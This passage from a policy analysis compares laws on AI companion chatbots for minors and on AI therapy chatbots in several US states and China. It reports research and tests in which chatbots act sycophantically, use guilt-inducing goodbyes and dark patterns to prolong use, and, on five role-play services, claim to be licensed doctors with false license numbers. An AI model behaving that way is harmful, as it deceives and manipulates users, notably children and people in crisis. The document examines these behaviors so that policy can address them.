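| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | No obscene matter or sexual abuse material |

Adam's Law bars fourteen behaviors, including some that New York's law doesn't mention. For example, a chatbot may not tell a child that they must buy something to keep their relationship with it going, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support.

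In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) reports that Gluck doubts operators can tell from New York's wording "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a student who asks a chatbot to play Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson is asking it to present itself as a human character. A chatbot that calls itself the student's tutor implies a professional relationship. If the student asks which of two opening sentences is better and the chatbot says it prefers the second, it has given a personal opinion. An operator could fix the last problem by having the chatbot say that the second sentence is clearer, but this would only change the phrasing, without protecting anyone.

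The ban on sycophancy is better targeted, since training pushes models toward sycophancy. But New York doesn't define the word, and a tutor has to be able to praise good work. California handles this better by testing for proportion to the context.

Two of New York's bans could make chatbots less safe for a child in crisis. One bars a chatbot from using health information that a minor shared in an earlier session. If a 15-year-old says on Monday night that she has stopped eating, the chatbot may not use that information when she starts a new session on Tuesday. The other ban stops a chatbot from raising emotions unprompted. In an experiment by Nepal and colleagues, some chatbots kept asking about the user's safety after the user had changed the subject to medieval history. With a minor in New York, those questions might be barred for going "beyond a direct response to a user prompt".

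An operator could reply that a question about safety isn't a question about emotions, or that a separate safety system stores the disclosure and the companion doesn't. Either argument might succeed, but New York's law has no safety exception, so a cautious operator may set its chatbot not to retain the disclosure. California avoided this problem by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of persistent memory. New York's attorney general can make rules under the law and should address this issue first.

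### Manipulative engagement

Washington's law will bar "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors from January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) quotes examples that include mimicking a romantic partnership and asking for gifts or in-app purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship. Oregon's and Connecticut's rules on manipulative engagement take effect on the same day. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut's rules cover encouraging isolation from family or friends and fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence". Connecticut's law doesn't define that phrase.

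Chatbots can also prolong use by making it hard to leave. Rauh and colleagues report that De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) observed manipulative goodbyes among the emotional cues in chatbot conversations. A character might answer "goodnight" by telling the child how lonely it will be. Under Adam's Law, that reply arguably both discourages a break and claims a capacity for emotion. New York's ban on emotional appeals should also cover it. Neither ban clearly covers replying with a cliffhanger, which could keep the child talking just as long without making the child feel guilty.

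Much of the pressure comes from parts of the app outside the conversation. Rauh and colleagues tested the five companion apps in their study before and after paying for a subscription, and returned after breaks of 4 and 25 hours to check for notifications. Two researchers then independently marked each app's dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer choices or manipulate information to benefit the designer at the user's expense. All five apps contained many. The researchers found 87 that involved false or misleading statements, or hidden or delayed information, and they disagreed about only four.

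Some features seem designed to prolong use. HiWaifu suggested similar characters every time the user closed a chat. Linky set new tasks daily and had slot-machine games. Replika's character kept a diary, which the researchers thought reinforced the illusion that it was active while the app was closed. The evaluation involved only a few exploratory messages and no child users, so it can't show how strongly a teenager would respond.

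The new laws cover little of this because they mostly regulate what the chatbot says. Adam's Law prohibits dark patterns only in the interface for its own safety features and parental controls, so it would not cover a slot machine elsewhere in the app. Connecticut may go further, since it also prohibits "optimizing user engagement in any manner that disregards" its protections for minors. Arizona's HB 2311, which never became law, had the most direct rule. It would have barred operators from giving known minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*.

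### California's defaults and audits

Adam's Law depends less on judging individual replies. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must, by default, turn off persistent memory and push notifications for them and limit their use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's. The text on GovBuddy applies the daily limit to companion chatbots "under the operator's control", so a child with apps from three companies could still spend six hours a day on them.

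The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. They may save a conversation and return to it later, provided the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The law also seems to let an operator turn full memory on by default for this age group if it has effective guardrails, which could include limits on long conversations or controls that stop the chatbot from returning to topics the operator considers risky. The concern is that memory may weaken a chatbot's other safety measures.

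If no parent links an account, the default settings stay on. This protects children whose parents pay no attention and would not have switched protections on themselves. It also means that a teenager who can't involve her parents, perhaps because they are the problem, can't loosen the settings. Operators must promote the parental controls and, by January 2028, test with children and parents whether people can find and use them.

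The law goes further than SB 243 on suicide. If an operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent risk of attempting suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, unless that risks serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or both. The text therefore lets operators offer the crisis line instead of alerting parents, although CalMatters reported that they will have to alert parents. An operator must notify a parent, where practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. It must then also keep the relevant records for at least three years.

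An operator also may not sell a child's personal information or use what the child says about herself to target advertising. It may still show an ad based on an interest in a product that she mentions during the same session.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take steps to reduce them. The risks include physical and financial harm, intrusions on privacy, unlawful discrimination, and severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child". If a court takes a reasonable child to be one in ordinary mental health, an operator might not have to consider how its chatbot affects the children most at risk, such as those who are already depressed. The operator must publish a summary of its safety measures but does not have to publish the assessment.

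Legislators removed independent audits from SB 243 before it passed, but Adam's Law requires them for children's safety. Existing products need their first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. Auditors will examine whether the operator has followed the law and how it tested its safeguards. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary.

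Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. This probably exempts most dedicated companion apps, the kind that did worst in Liao and colleagues' tests, and means the audits apply mainly to large companies that run general-purpose chatbots. Audits are expensive for small companies, but requiring a cheaper audit would have been better than exempting them for five years.

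### When a condition becomes a ban

According to Mondaq, Connecticut's law bars operators from offering minors an AI companion that could foreseeably encourage harmful behavior, become romantic or sexual with them, give mental health care without authorization, or manipulate them into staying engaged. On this description, the state would have to show only that a chatbot was capable of these things and that the operator could have foreseen it, not that the chatbot had done any of them to a child.

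Almost any misbehavior by a language model is loosely foreseeable, and published tests make it more so. In Liao and colleagues' evaluation, even the best-performing chatbot behaved harmfully in some conversations with simulated people in crisis. Those behaviors don't exactly match Connecticut's list, but a company that had read the results would struggle to call such failures unforeseeable.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the definition appears to cover every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers, so the law may work as a ban on chatbots for anyone under 18. *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation*, from the law firm Sidley, predicts age gating or significant redesigns of general chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the definition more targeted because a system must be able to sustain a relationship over time, although Tobey and colleagues describe the definition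 more broadly. The Forum also reads the duty more mildly, as a requirement to prevent the listed conduct before offering the chatbot to minors.

The narrower definition may not help general-purpose chatbots much, since one with persistent memory can sustain a relationship. But the Forum's milder reading of the duty seems right, because the same law requires hourly notices for minors and tools for minors and their parents to manage screen time, which would be pointless if no minor could use a chatbot. A court would probably ask whether the operator had done enough to prevent the conduct, not whether a user could ever get the chatbot to engage in it.

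California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar test, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have barred companies from offering chatbots to anyone under 18 unless they could ensure the chatbots couldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to the Associated Press' *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. Newsom supported the bill's aim but said that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products.

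Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, wanted to ensure "that our children are not the subject of companion chatbots and AI therapists", Gizmodo reported. It also cited a report that technology companies lobbied heavily before the veto. Regardless of the lobbying, Newsom's objection was sound, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never say certain things. Bauer-Kahan later co-authored Adam's Law, which requires reasonable measures instead of a guarantee, and OpenAI supported it.

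Arizona's governor vetoed HB 2311 in June 2026 over its enforcement provisions. Much like laws in other states, the bill required operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence or romance with minors. The governor said that it prohibited families from suing, limited their damages and restricted the state's ability to bring actions. Only the attorney general could have sought penalties, which were $1,000 per violation, capped at $500,000 per operator. The bill also barred the attorney general from expanding its requirements through rules or settlements. A large company could have treated a maximum penalty of $500,000 as a business expense, so the bill would have protected children less than its prohibitions suggest.

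A few measures bar a product outright. In September 2026, Newsom signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, CalMatters reports. Toys are easier to ban than apps because the buyer knows the user is a child and no adult loses access. The proposed federal GUARD Act (see "Congress, preemption and free speech") and China's ban on virtual partners for minors (see "National rules outside the United States") apply the same approach to software.

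### Whether bans cut teenagers off from support

Critics of these laws warn that teenagers will lose something useful. The Business Council of New York State argued that an earlier version of New York's bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. The council was mainly concerned about education and research, but emotional support is a harder question. Many of the young people who take their problems to a chatbot have told nobody else, and some might not turn to a person if the chatbot became colder.

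The best evidence on both sides comes from teenagers' own accounts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* used a language model to search 895,600 Reddit posts for those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds, then analyzed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. The writers described companions as a source of comfort and recognition, and as a place to explore their identity or rehearse relationships. They also described emotional dependence, companions replacing people, and disrupted schoolwork. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress.

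The study can't show how common any of this is. Its search favored posts that combined attachment with distress or impairment, and the model that extracted quotations was told to prioritize topics such as dependence and difficulty stopping. Contented users who never posted about a problem are therefore mostly missing. No one verified the writers' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, the classifier was correct for 95% of the posts it labeled as teenagers' but missed about a quarter of the posts it should have included.

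Still, the accounts suggest why these laws are hard to write. The researchers attribute attachment to a companion's responsiveness, its memory of a shared past and the user's sense that it is a particular individual. Responsiveness and memory also make a companion useful to a teenager with a problem, so banning either would remove some of the benefit along with the risk.

Supporters of the laws can answer that none of them stops a teenager from describing a problem and getting a kind, useful reply. New York bars chatbots from asking unprompted questions about emotions, but not from answering a user who raises them. California bars encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot for emotional support, which is different from providing support. A bullied teenager doesn't need a chatbot to declare its love or ask her to keep secrets, and a chatbot that tells her not to confide in adults cuts her off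 from support.

This answer is convincing for romance, guilt and secrecy, where a teenager loses little from a ban, but it is weaker for memory. Under New York's law, a 17-year-old with an abusive parent would have to explain the situation again in every session, and no one could change that until he turned 18. California lets a parent turn memory on, but that won't help him. His best hope there is the looser rule for 16- and 17-year-olds, which would help only if operators decide the required guardrails are worth building.

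On 1 January 2027, operators in New York must withdraw the barred features from every known minor and everyone whose age they haven't checked, with no duty to warn them first. A 15-year-old who has grown attached to a companion after talking to it every night for a year could find that it suddenly no longer remembers her. The Reddit study found that platform changes and service interruptions affected how much control users had over these relationships. It recommends both technical and emotional support for leaving, but New York's law requires neither. In the less than a month that remains, operators can soften the change by explaining it to users and suggesting other people to talk to.

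## Restricting AI therapy

States restrict AI therapy in three main ways. Illinois bars anyone from offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. Tennessee bars companies from presenting a chatbot as a mental health professional. Utah lets companies sell mental health chatbots but regulates disclosure, data and advertising. Nevada combines the first two approaches. All four states' laws are in force as of December 2026.

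### Which states have bans

Published counts of these state laws conflict. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) names Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tobey and colleagues list eight states with laws solely on mental health chatbots, adding Delaware and Utah but omitting Colorado. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists six. It is an app company's survey, and its count is lower because it leaves out laws the company couldn't read on an official site.

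Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a ban. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont bar companies from offering therapy by chatbot, whatever they call the chatbot. Nevada bars only systems programmed specifically to provide therapy. So five states ban some kind of AI therapy product. Tennessee's law restricts only what companies claim about their products, so it doesn't count as a ban.

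Colorado probably doesn't belong there either. According to the Colorado General Assembly, an earlier version of the state's bill would have barred any company from offering psychotherapy without a regulated professional. The official summary of the act that passed, the Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), instead begins with limits on the professionals. The heading of the new section in the Assembly's session law also refers to "permitted use by regulated individuals" and doesn't mention companies or trade practices. Delaware is harder to place, because Tobey and colleagues don't describe its law.

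| State | What the law does | Penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Bars therapy not conducted by a licensed professional | Up to $10,000 per violation | Yes |
| Maine | Bars therapy not provided by a licensed professional | Possible unfair trade practice claim | Yes |
| Rhode Island | Bars therapy not conducted by a licensed professional | None stated for offering therapy | Yes |
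| Vermont | Bars companies from offering mental health services without a professional | Consumer protection remedies, including private suits | Yes |
| Nevada | Bars therapy claims and systems "specifically programmed" to give care | Up to $15,000 per violation | Yes |
| Tennessee | Bars presenting AI as a mental health professional | $5,000 per violation, and private suits | Yes |
| Utah | Permits mental health chatbots on conditions | Up to $2,500 per violation | Yes |
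| Colorado | Limits what clinicians may let AI do | Discipline by a licensing board | Yes |

California's governor vetoed a 2026 bill that would have restricted AI therapy. Senator Steve Padilla wrote the bill to let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy itself, according to Ibarra (2026), in *California Lawmakers Try to Set Some Limits*. *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) identifies it as SB 903. Since January 2026, a narrower California law, AB 489, has barred AI products from implying that they hold a health care license. In July 2027, Adam's Law will add limits on treating children.

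### Barring the practice of therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer such services to the public unless a licensed professional conducts them. Selling an app as a treatment for anxiety is therefore illegal, even if psychologists designed it. Hiring a therapist to supervise the app doesn't make it legal, because the act also forbids licensed professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients. Some companies have withdrawn their therapy apps from states with such laws (see "How companies have responded").

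The act is less clear about an app that promises only to help people feel calmer. "Improve" is a broad word, and an app can improve someone's mental health without treating an illness. The act exempts "self-help materials and educational resources" that don't purport to offer therapy. A recorded meditation easily qualifies. A chatbot that writes a different reply to every user less obviously counts as "materials", though its maker could argue that it is a self-help book in a new form. The exemption for peer support doesn't cover a chatbot, since the act defines peer support as services from "individuals with lived experience".

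Other states copied this model but changed what it covers. The amended text of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) drops "improve" and covers only services to diagnose or treat, so a wellness app faces less legal risk there than in Illinois. It also exempts any AI tool that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed and cleared. Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) gives the effective date as 22 June 2026.

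The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026), in force since 17 June, covers services provided through both "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". A therapeutic decision is a final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot that comforts users and suggests a walk probably makes no such decision, while one that diagnoses depression and chooses a course of exercises probably does. Vermont's definition of a mental health professional also includes unlicensed psychotherapists on a state roster, so the law is concerned less with licenses than with whether a human provides the care.

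Maine's governor signed *LD 2082* (2026) in April, and it took effect in July. According to Orrick, the law exempts approved research and AI treatments that federal health authorities have authorized. Rhode Island and Vermont also exempt approved research. Illinois and Nevada don't, which could make it hard to test a therapy chatbot on the people it is meant for. The Illinois General Assembly has considered a bill to add a limited research exemption. That would be sensible, because a state that bars an unproven treatment should at least let researchers find out whether it works.

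The penalties vary more than the bans. Illinois can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. Vermont gives private parties the same rights they have under the state's consumer protection law. Rhode Island's amended text lets a state health office investigate any violation but specifies penalties only for breaches of confidentiality. A company that offered a therapy chatbot there might be investigated but not fined, unless regulations or another law provided for a fine.

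### Barring the claim

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) contains two rules for AI companies. The first bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. The second bars them from stating or implying that a system can provide such care, or that it is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor. The second rule applies to any AI system, including a companion app not designed for therapy.

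It also covers claims the chatbot makes to users, but only if the company "knowingly" caused or programmed it to make them. Users write many of Character.AI's characters, so the company could argue that a user created a fake therapist. That argument gets weaker if the company leaves such characters up after regulators or reporters have told it about them.

Tennessee's one-sentence rule bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing "to the public" that the system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional (LexBlog, 2026). That wording clearly covers advertisements, but it may not cover a chatbot's message to one user, in which case the law would not cover the most persuasive kind of false claim. However, the law includes a private right of action, so an injured user could ask a court to settle the question without waiting for the state to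 act.

Several companion laws contain similar rules. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Idaho enacted its ban on such claims in the same week as Tennessee. Nebraska bars a conversational AI service from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado's companion law applies a similar rule to other professions, including dietitians and attorneys. The Idaho, Nebraska and Colorado laws take effect in 2027.

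### False license numbers in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania isn't on any of the three lists, but it has acted against chatbots that pose as professionals. A task force in its Department of State began looking for them in February 2026, and in May the state sued Character.AI. The state alleges that a character on the service posed as a doctor, and its case relies heavily on the allegation that the character gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number.

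*Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) describes how reporters at Spotlight PA, a news organization, then tried the same thing with ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor or wrote a description of one, listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania license number when prompted. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

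The five services didn't all respond the same way. The Replika character first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It produced a license number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A user who has just done that is unlikely to believe the number. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna" is more worrying, because the character already existed, had more than 1,300 followers, and told the reporter that the symptoms could come from depression. Someone who finds a character like that didn't create it and may not know which parts are fictional.

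The newsroom's test shows that the conduct in the Pennsylvania suit isn't unique to Character.AI, and that developers can avoid it, since three of the most widely used chatbots did. A small test by one newsroom can't show how often users receive false credentials or how many believe them, but the results are a good argument for banning false credentials on every kind of chatbot. Users would lose almost nothing under such a ban, because they don't need a fake license number to get emotional support.

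An AI disclosure is a poor substitute for this ban. Users who are told that "Dr. Jenna" is a machine may still believe it is medically qualified, and some might find it plausible that a state had licensed an AI doctor.

### Permitting the product

Utah instead assumes that people will use mental health chatbots and that the state should make them safer. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot as one that uses generative AI to hold conversations similar to those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. A chatbot meets the definition only if its supplier also represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help a user manage or treat a mental health condition. The definition excludes software that only plays scripted exercises or matches people with human therapists.

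The supplier must disclose that the chatbot is AI before a user first gets access, again when the user returns after more than a week away, and whenever the user asks. Someone who uses the chatbot every day might therefore see the notice only once. This rule is much less strict than New York's.

The privacy rules are stricter. A supplier may not sell or share a user's identifiable health information or anything the user types, except with the user's health care provider, the user's health plan, and contractors needed to run the chatbot. The exception for contractors matters because many apps send each message to another company's language model. But the exceptions mention only health information, not other user input. Under a literal reading, an app could send its model provider a user's account of a panic attack but not a remark about football. A regulator would be unlikely to enforce the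 rule that way, but the legislature should fix the wording.

Utah allows a mental health chatbot to advertise a product in conversation if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship, though some summaries suggest that the state bans advertising. The supplier may not use what the user has typed to choose the product or decide how to present it. For example, the chatbot may not respond to a message about insomnia with an advertisement for sleeping pills, but it may recommend a therapist.

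The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation, and a court can order it to give up the money it made by breaking the law. Each violation of an order can cost the supplier up to another $5,000.

### What Utah's defense protects

Utah also offers suppliers a legal defense, set out in Counsel Stack's copy of the relevant section, *Mental health chatbots*. The defense applies only to accusations of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law, such as practicing therapy without a license. It doesn't cover selling users' data or failing to disclose that the chatbot is AI.

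To qualify, a supplier must write a safety policy, file it with the state, pay a fee and follow the policy. It must also keep records of the models and training data behind the chatbot. The policy has to describe how the supplier does the following, among other things:

- involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot;
- tests it before release and regularly afterwards;
- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm;
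- puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

The testing requirement obliges the supplier to ensure that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed professional. To show this properly, the supplier would need to know how often human therapists harm their clients, and then run a study large enough to detect rare harms from the chatbot. Few companies could do this. In practice, a court may have to accept weaker evidence, such as expert review of sample conversations.

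A supplier must file its policy to get the defense, but the section doesn't require the state to approve the policy. A supplier can also sell a chatbot in Utah without a policy if it accepts the risk of a licensing case. And because a supplier loses the defense if it breaks any part of its own policy, it has a reason to promise as little as the section allows. Despite these weaknesses, Utah is the only one of these states that gives a company a reason to test a therapy chatbot before selling it, since a ban encourages the company to stop selling the product or call it something else.

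### What clinicians may still do with AI

Most of these laws also regulate licensed therapists. They generally allow AI for paperwork but differ on whether it may talk to a client as part of treatment.

| State | May AI talk to a client as part of treatment? |
|---|---|
| Illinois | No |
| Nevada | No |
| Colorado | Only while the clinician, the client and the AI interact in real time |
| Rhode Island (amended text) | Yes, within an established treatment relationship and with consent |
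| Vermont | Apparently, if the professional reviews and approves the services |

In Illinois, a therapist may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills, prepare notes and find referrals. If the software works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice of the software's purpose and agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement. AI may draft a treatment plan, but only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

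Illinois therapists also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if the therapist reviews its output. This rules out software that guesses a client's mood from facial expressions, which is probably the intended target. But it might also rule out a note-taking tool that flags signs of suicidal thinking the therapist missed. That would be a bad result, since the therapist would still decide how to respond.

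Nevada lets therapists use AI only for administrative tasks, and a therapist who uses it to manage session notes must independently check the notes for accuracy. A violation counts as unprofessional conduct. The same law bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of counselors, psychologists and social workers. Maine permits the use of AI for administrative and "supplementary" support, Morrison Foerster reports.

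Colorado's rules have applied since 12 August 2026, according to DHInsights' *Mental healthcare is becoming the proving ground for AI regulation* (2026). They require the therapist to take part in real time, so a client can't use a chatbot between weekly sessions as part of treatment. A chatbot would be most useful then, since the therapist isn't available.

Rhode Island's amended text deals with this better. It lets a provider use AI to communicate with an existing patient and makes the provider responsible for clinical judgment and reasonable oversight, but not for the vendor's algorithms. It also states that therapists may discuss software that clients already use on their own. Setzer's therapist didn't know about Character.AI, so a rule that encourages this conversation could be more useful than another limit on note-taking.

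### The federal medical device route

Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA judges intent largely by what the maker claims. A company therefore generally needs the FDA's authorization before it sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression. The agency has authorized apps that deliver therapy exercises, such as Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression, but Rejoyn's lessons are scripted.

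Wellness products avoid this process. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, provided it is unrelated to treating a disease. Under its guidance, the FDA also leaves low-risk products alone if they make only general claims, such as helping people relax or manage stress. Two apps could therefore use the same language model and hold nearly the same conversations, but only the one whose claims mention depression would need authorization.

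The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. By then, the agency had not authorized any generative AI device for treating a mental health condition. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and then versions that people could use without a prescription or that treated children. The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA, and the meeting didn't change any rules. When the agency revised its wellness guidance in January 2026, it kept the distinction between general wellness claims and claims to treat disease.

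A chatbot that meets federal requirements may still violate state law. A company can satisfy the FDA by promising to improve mental wellness rather than treat an illness, but Illinois uses the word "improve" in its definition of therapy. The Illinois and Nevada laws also have no exception for FDA-authorized products, so even a chatbot that had passed federal review could be illegal to offer there.

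Vermont allows products that the FDA has "authorized, cleared, or approved", but only if a mental health professional prescribes or recommends them. Rhode Island's amended text exempts only tools that the FDA has "reviewed and cleared". The FDA usually clears a device because it is similar to one already on the market, while a new kind of device may instead receive a De Novo grant. If the first therapy chatbot to pass FDA review receives a De Novo grant, as it might, its maker would have to persuade Rhode Island that "cleared" covers any form of FDA authorization.

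### Trials and tests

The best-known evidence in favor of therapy chatbots is a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built and trained for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. The participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Both groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list.

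These effects are large, but comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make it look more effective. People who know they are being treated often improve partly because they expect to, and people on a waiting list know they are receiving nothing. The trial had no group that saw a human therapist, so it can't show that Therabot works as well as one or meets Utah's standard of posing no greater risk than one. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when a reply was inappropriate or a participant seemed to be in danger. The results therefore apply to a supervised chatbot, which is different from an app that someone uses without supervision.

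Other tests found serious faults. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Moore, Grabb and colleagues gave language models descriptions of people with different mental health conditions and asked the models questions such as whether they would work closely with the person described. The models showed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than toward people with depression. Models and commercial therapy chatbots also sometimes went along with delusions or missed veiled signs of suicidal intent.

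Companies have replaced the models in that study, so its results don't show how current ones behave. The 2026 tests by Liao and colleagues, described earlier, are more relevant. Of the products tested, Character.AI's therapist character had the largest share of conversations with repeated harmful behavior.

The two bodies of evidence concern different products, so they don't contradict each other. Therabot's makers trained it for treatment and monitored it closely, while a user can create a therapist character on a role-playing site with a short description. A law that treats both as "AI therapy" will be too strict on the first or too lenient on the second.

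*Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents a new form of "safe and effective treatment". The Therabot trial gives some support to the claim of effectiveness, at least over a few weeks. It was far too small to establish safety, since the worst harms are rare and a group of 210 people could easily include no one who would suffer them. But the critics are right that a ban with no exception for research or FDA authorization would still apply after better trials had settled whether the treatment is safe and effective.

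### Escaping the law with a disclaimer

The main objection to these laws is that they don't cover the chatbots most people use. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a therapist, but many people ask chatbots like it for mental health advice. If a general-purpose chatbot can avoid the law by saying it doesn't provide therapy, the bans mainly affect the smaller companies that openly offer it. The table applies four of the laws to three invented products.

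| Product | Illinois | Nevada | Tennessee | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative app sold as treatment for anxiety | Barred | Barred | Allowed if not presented as a professional | Allowed on conditions |
| General-purpose chatbot that disclaims therapy | Probably allowed | Allowed if it makes no therapy claims | Allowed | Allowed, possibly on conditions |
| Role-play character that claims to be a licensed therapist | Probably barred | Barred if the company knowingly caused the claim | Unclear | Must disclose that it is AI, and may break licensing law |

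The objection is strongest in Tennessee, where the law requires nothing of a company that doesn't present its chatbot as a professional. It is nearly as strong in Nevada, where the law restricts chatbots programmed "specifically" to provide mental health care. General-purpose chatbots are not programmed specifically for that, even if they can discuss a panic attack as fluently as a therapy app.

How the Illinois law applies is less certain. It bans providing therapy as well as advertising it, so a disclaimer shouldn't protect a company whose product actually provides therapy. But the definition covers services "provided to" treat or improve mental health, which suggests that purpose matters. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it provides a tool for many tasks and that users choose to discuss their feelings. A court would probably accept this argument, partly because rejecting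 it would make almost every chatbot illegal in Illinois.

A disclaimer may not exempt a chatbot from Utah's law. Whether the law applies depends partly on whether a reasonable person would believe that the chatbot can help someone manage a mental health condition, even if its maker denies it. That belief seems common, since most of the young people in McBain's survey who had sought mental health advice from chatbots found it at least somewhat helpful. The state would also have to show that the chatbot's conversations resemble those with a therapist, which wouldn't be difficult in the case of someone who discusses their anxiety with ChatGPT every night. Utah could therefore apply its privacy and advertising rules to a general-purpose chatbot, although the statute doesn't make clear whether the rules would cover every conversation or only those about mental health.

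Defenders of the bans can reply that people who believe they are in therapy may stop looking for a therapist, when they might have kept looking if they knew they were talking to a general assistant. This is plausible and justifies the rules against false credentials, but it is a weaker reason to ban an app that openly describes itself as software and has good trial results. People who can't get that app won't necessarily find a human therapist, since many turn to chatbots because therapy is expensive or unavailable. Some will ask ChatGPT instead, though they know of no therapist who helped design it and neither Illinois nor Nevada requires anyone to test it as a treatment.

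## National rules outside the United States

The US laws mostly regulate what chatbots say and which features children can use. China also regulates emotional dependence, in both adults and children. The EU, Australia and the UK apply broader laws on AI, data and online safety to companion chatbots. As of December 2026, China's measures, Australia's codes, and the EU's disclosure duty and ban on harmful manipulation are in force. The EU's rules for high-risk AI are not in force. The UK's law is in force but covers only some chatbots.

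### How China defines a companion

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other agencies issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic" (human-like) services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as emotional care, companionship and support, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are excluded only if they don't involve this kind of interaction.

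The regulator's December 2025 draft (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) didn't require the emotional interaction to be sustained. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that the rules' effect would depend on whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final wording is narrower and probably excludes a bank's chatbot that expresses sympathy to a customer once.

China's AI companion rules are less clear about a general-purpose chatbot that someone confides in every night. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that the measures leave much of the judgment to providers. Under these rules, unlike New York's 2025 law, a work assistant loses its exemption once it provides sustained emotional interaction, however its maker markets it. The provider is therefore responsible for noticing when that happens.

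### What operators owe every user

Operators in China must tell users that they are dealing with AI, not a person, and after every two hours of continuous use must remind them to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the reminder as applying to users who show signs of dependence, but the rules require it for all users. In a five-hour session, an adult in China would get time reminders at hours 2 and 4, while an adult in California might get no notice.

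If an operator finds that a user is becoming overly dependent, it must show a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that the replies come from AI. This notice has the same weakness as the US ones, since most adults who are attached to a chatbot already know it is AI.

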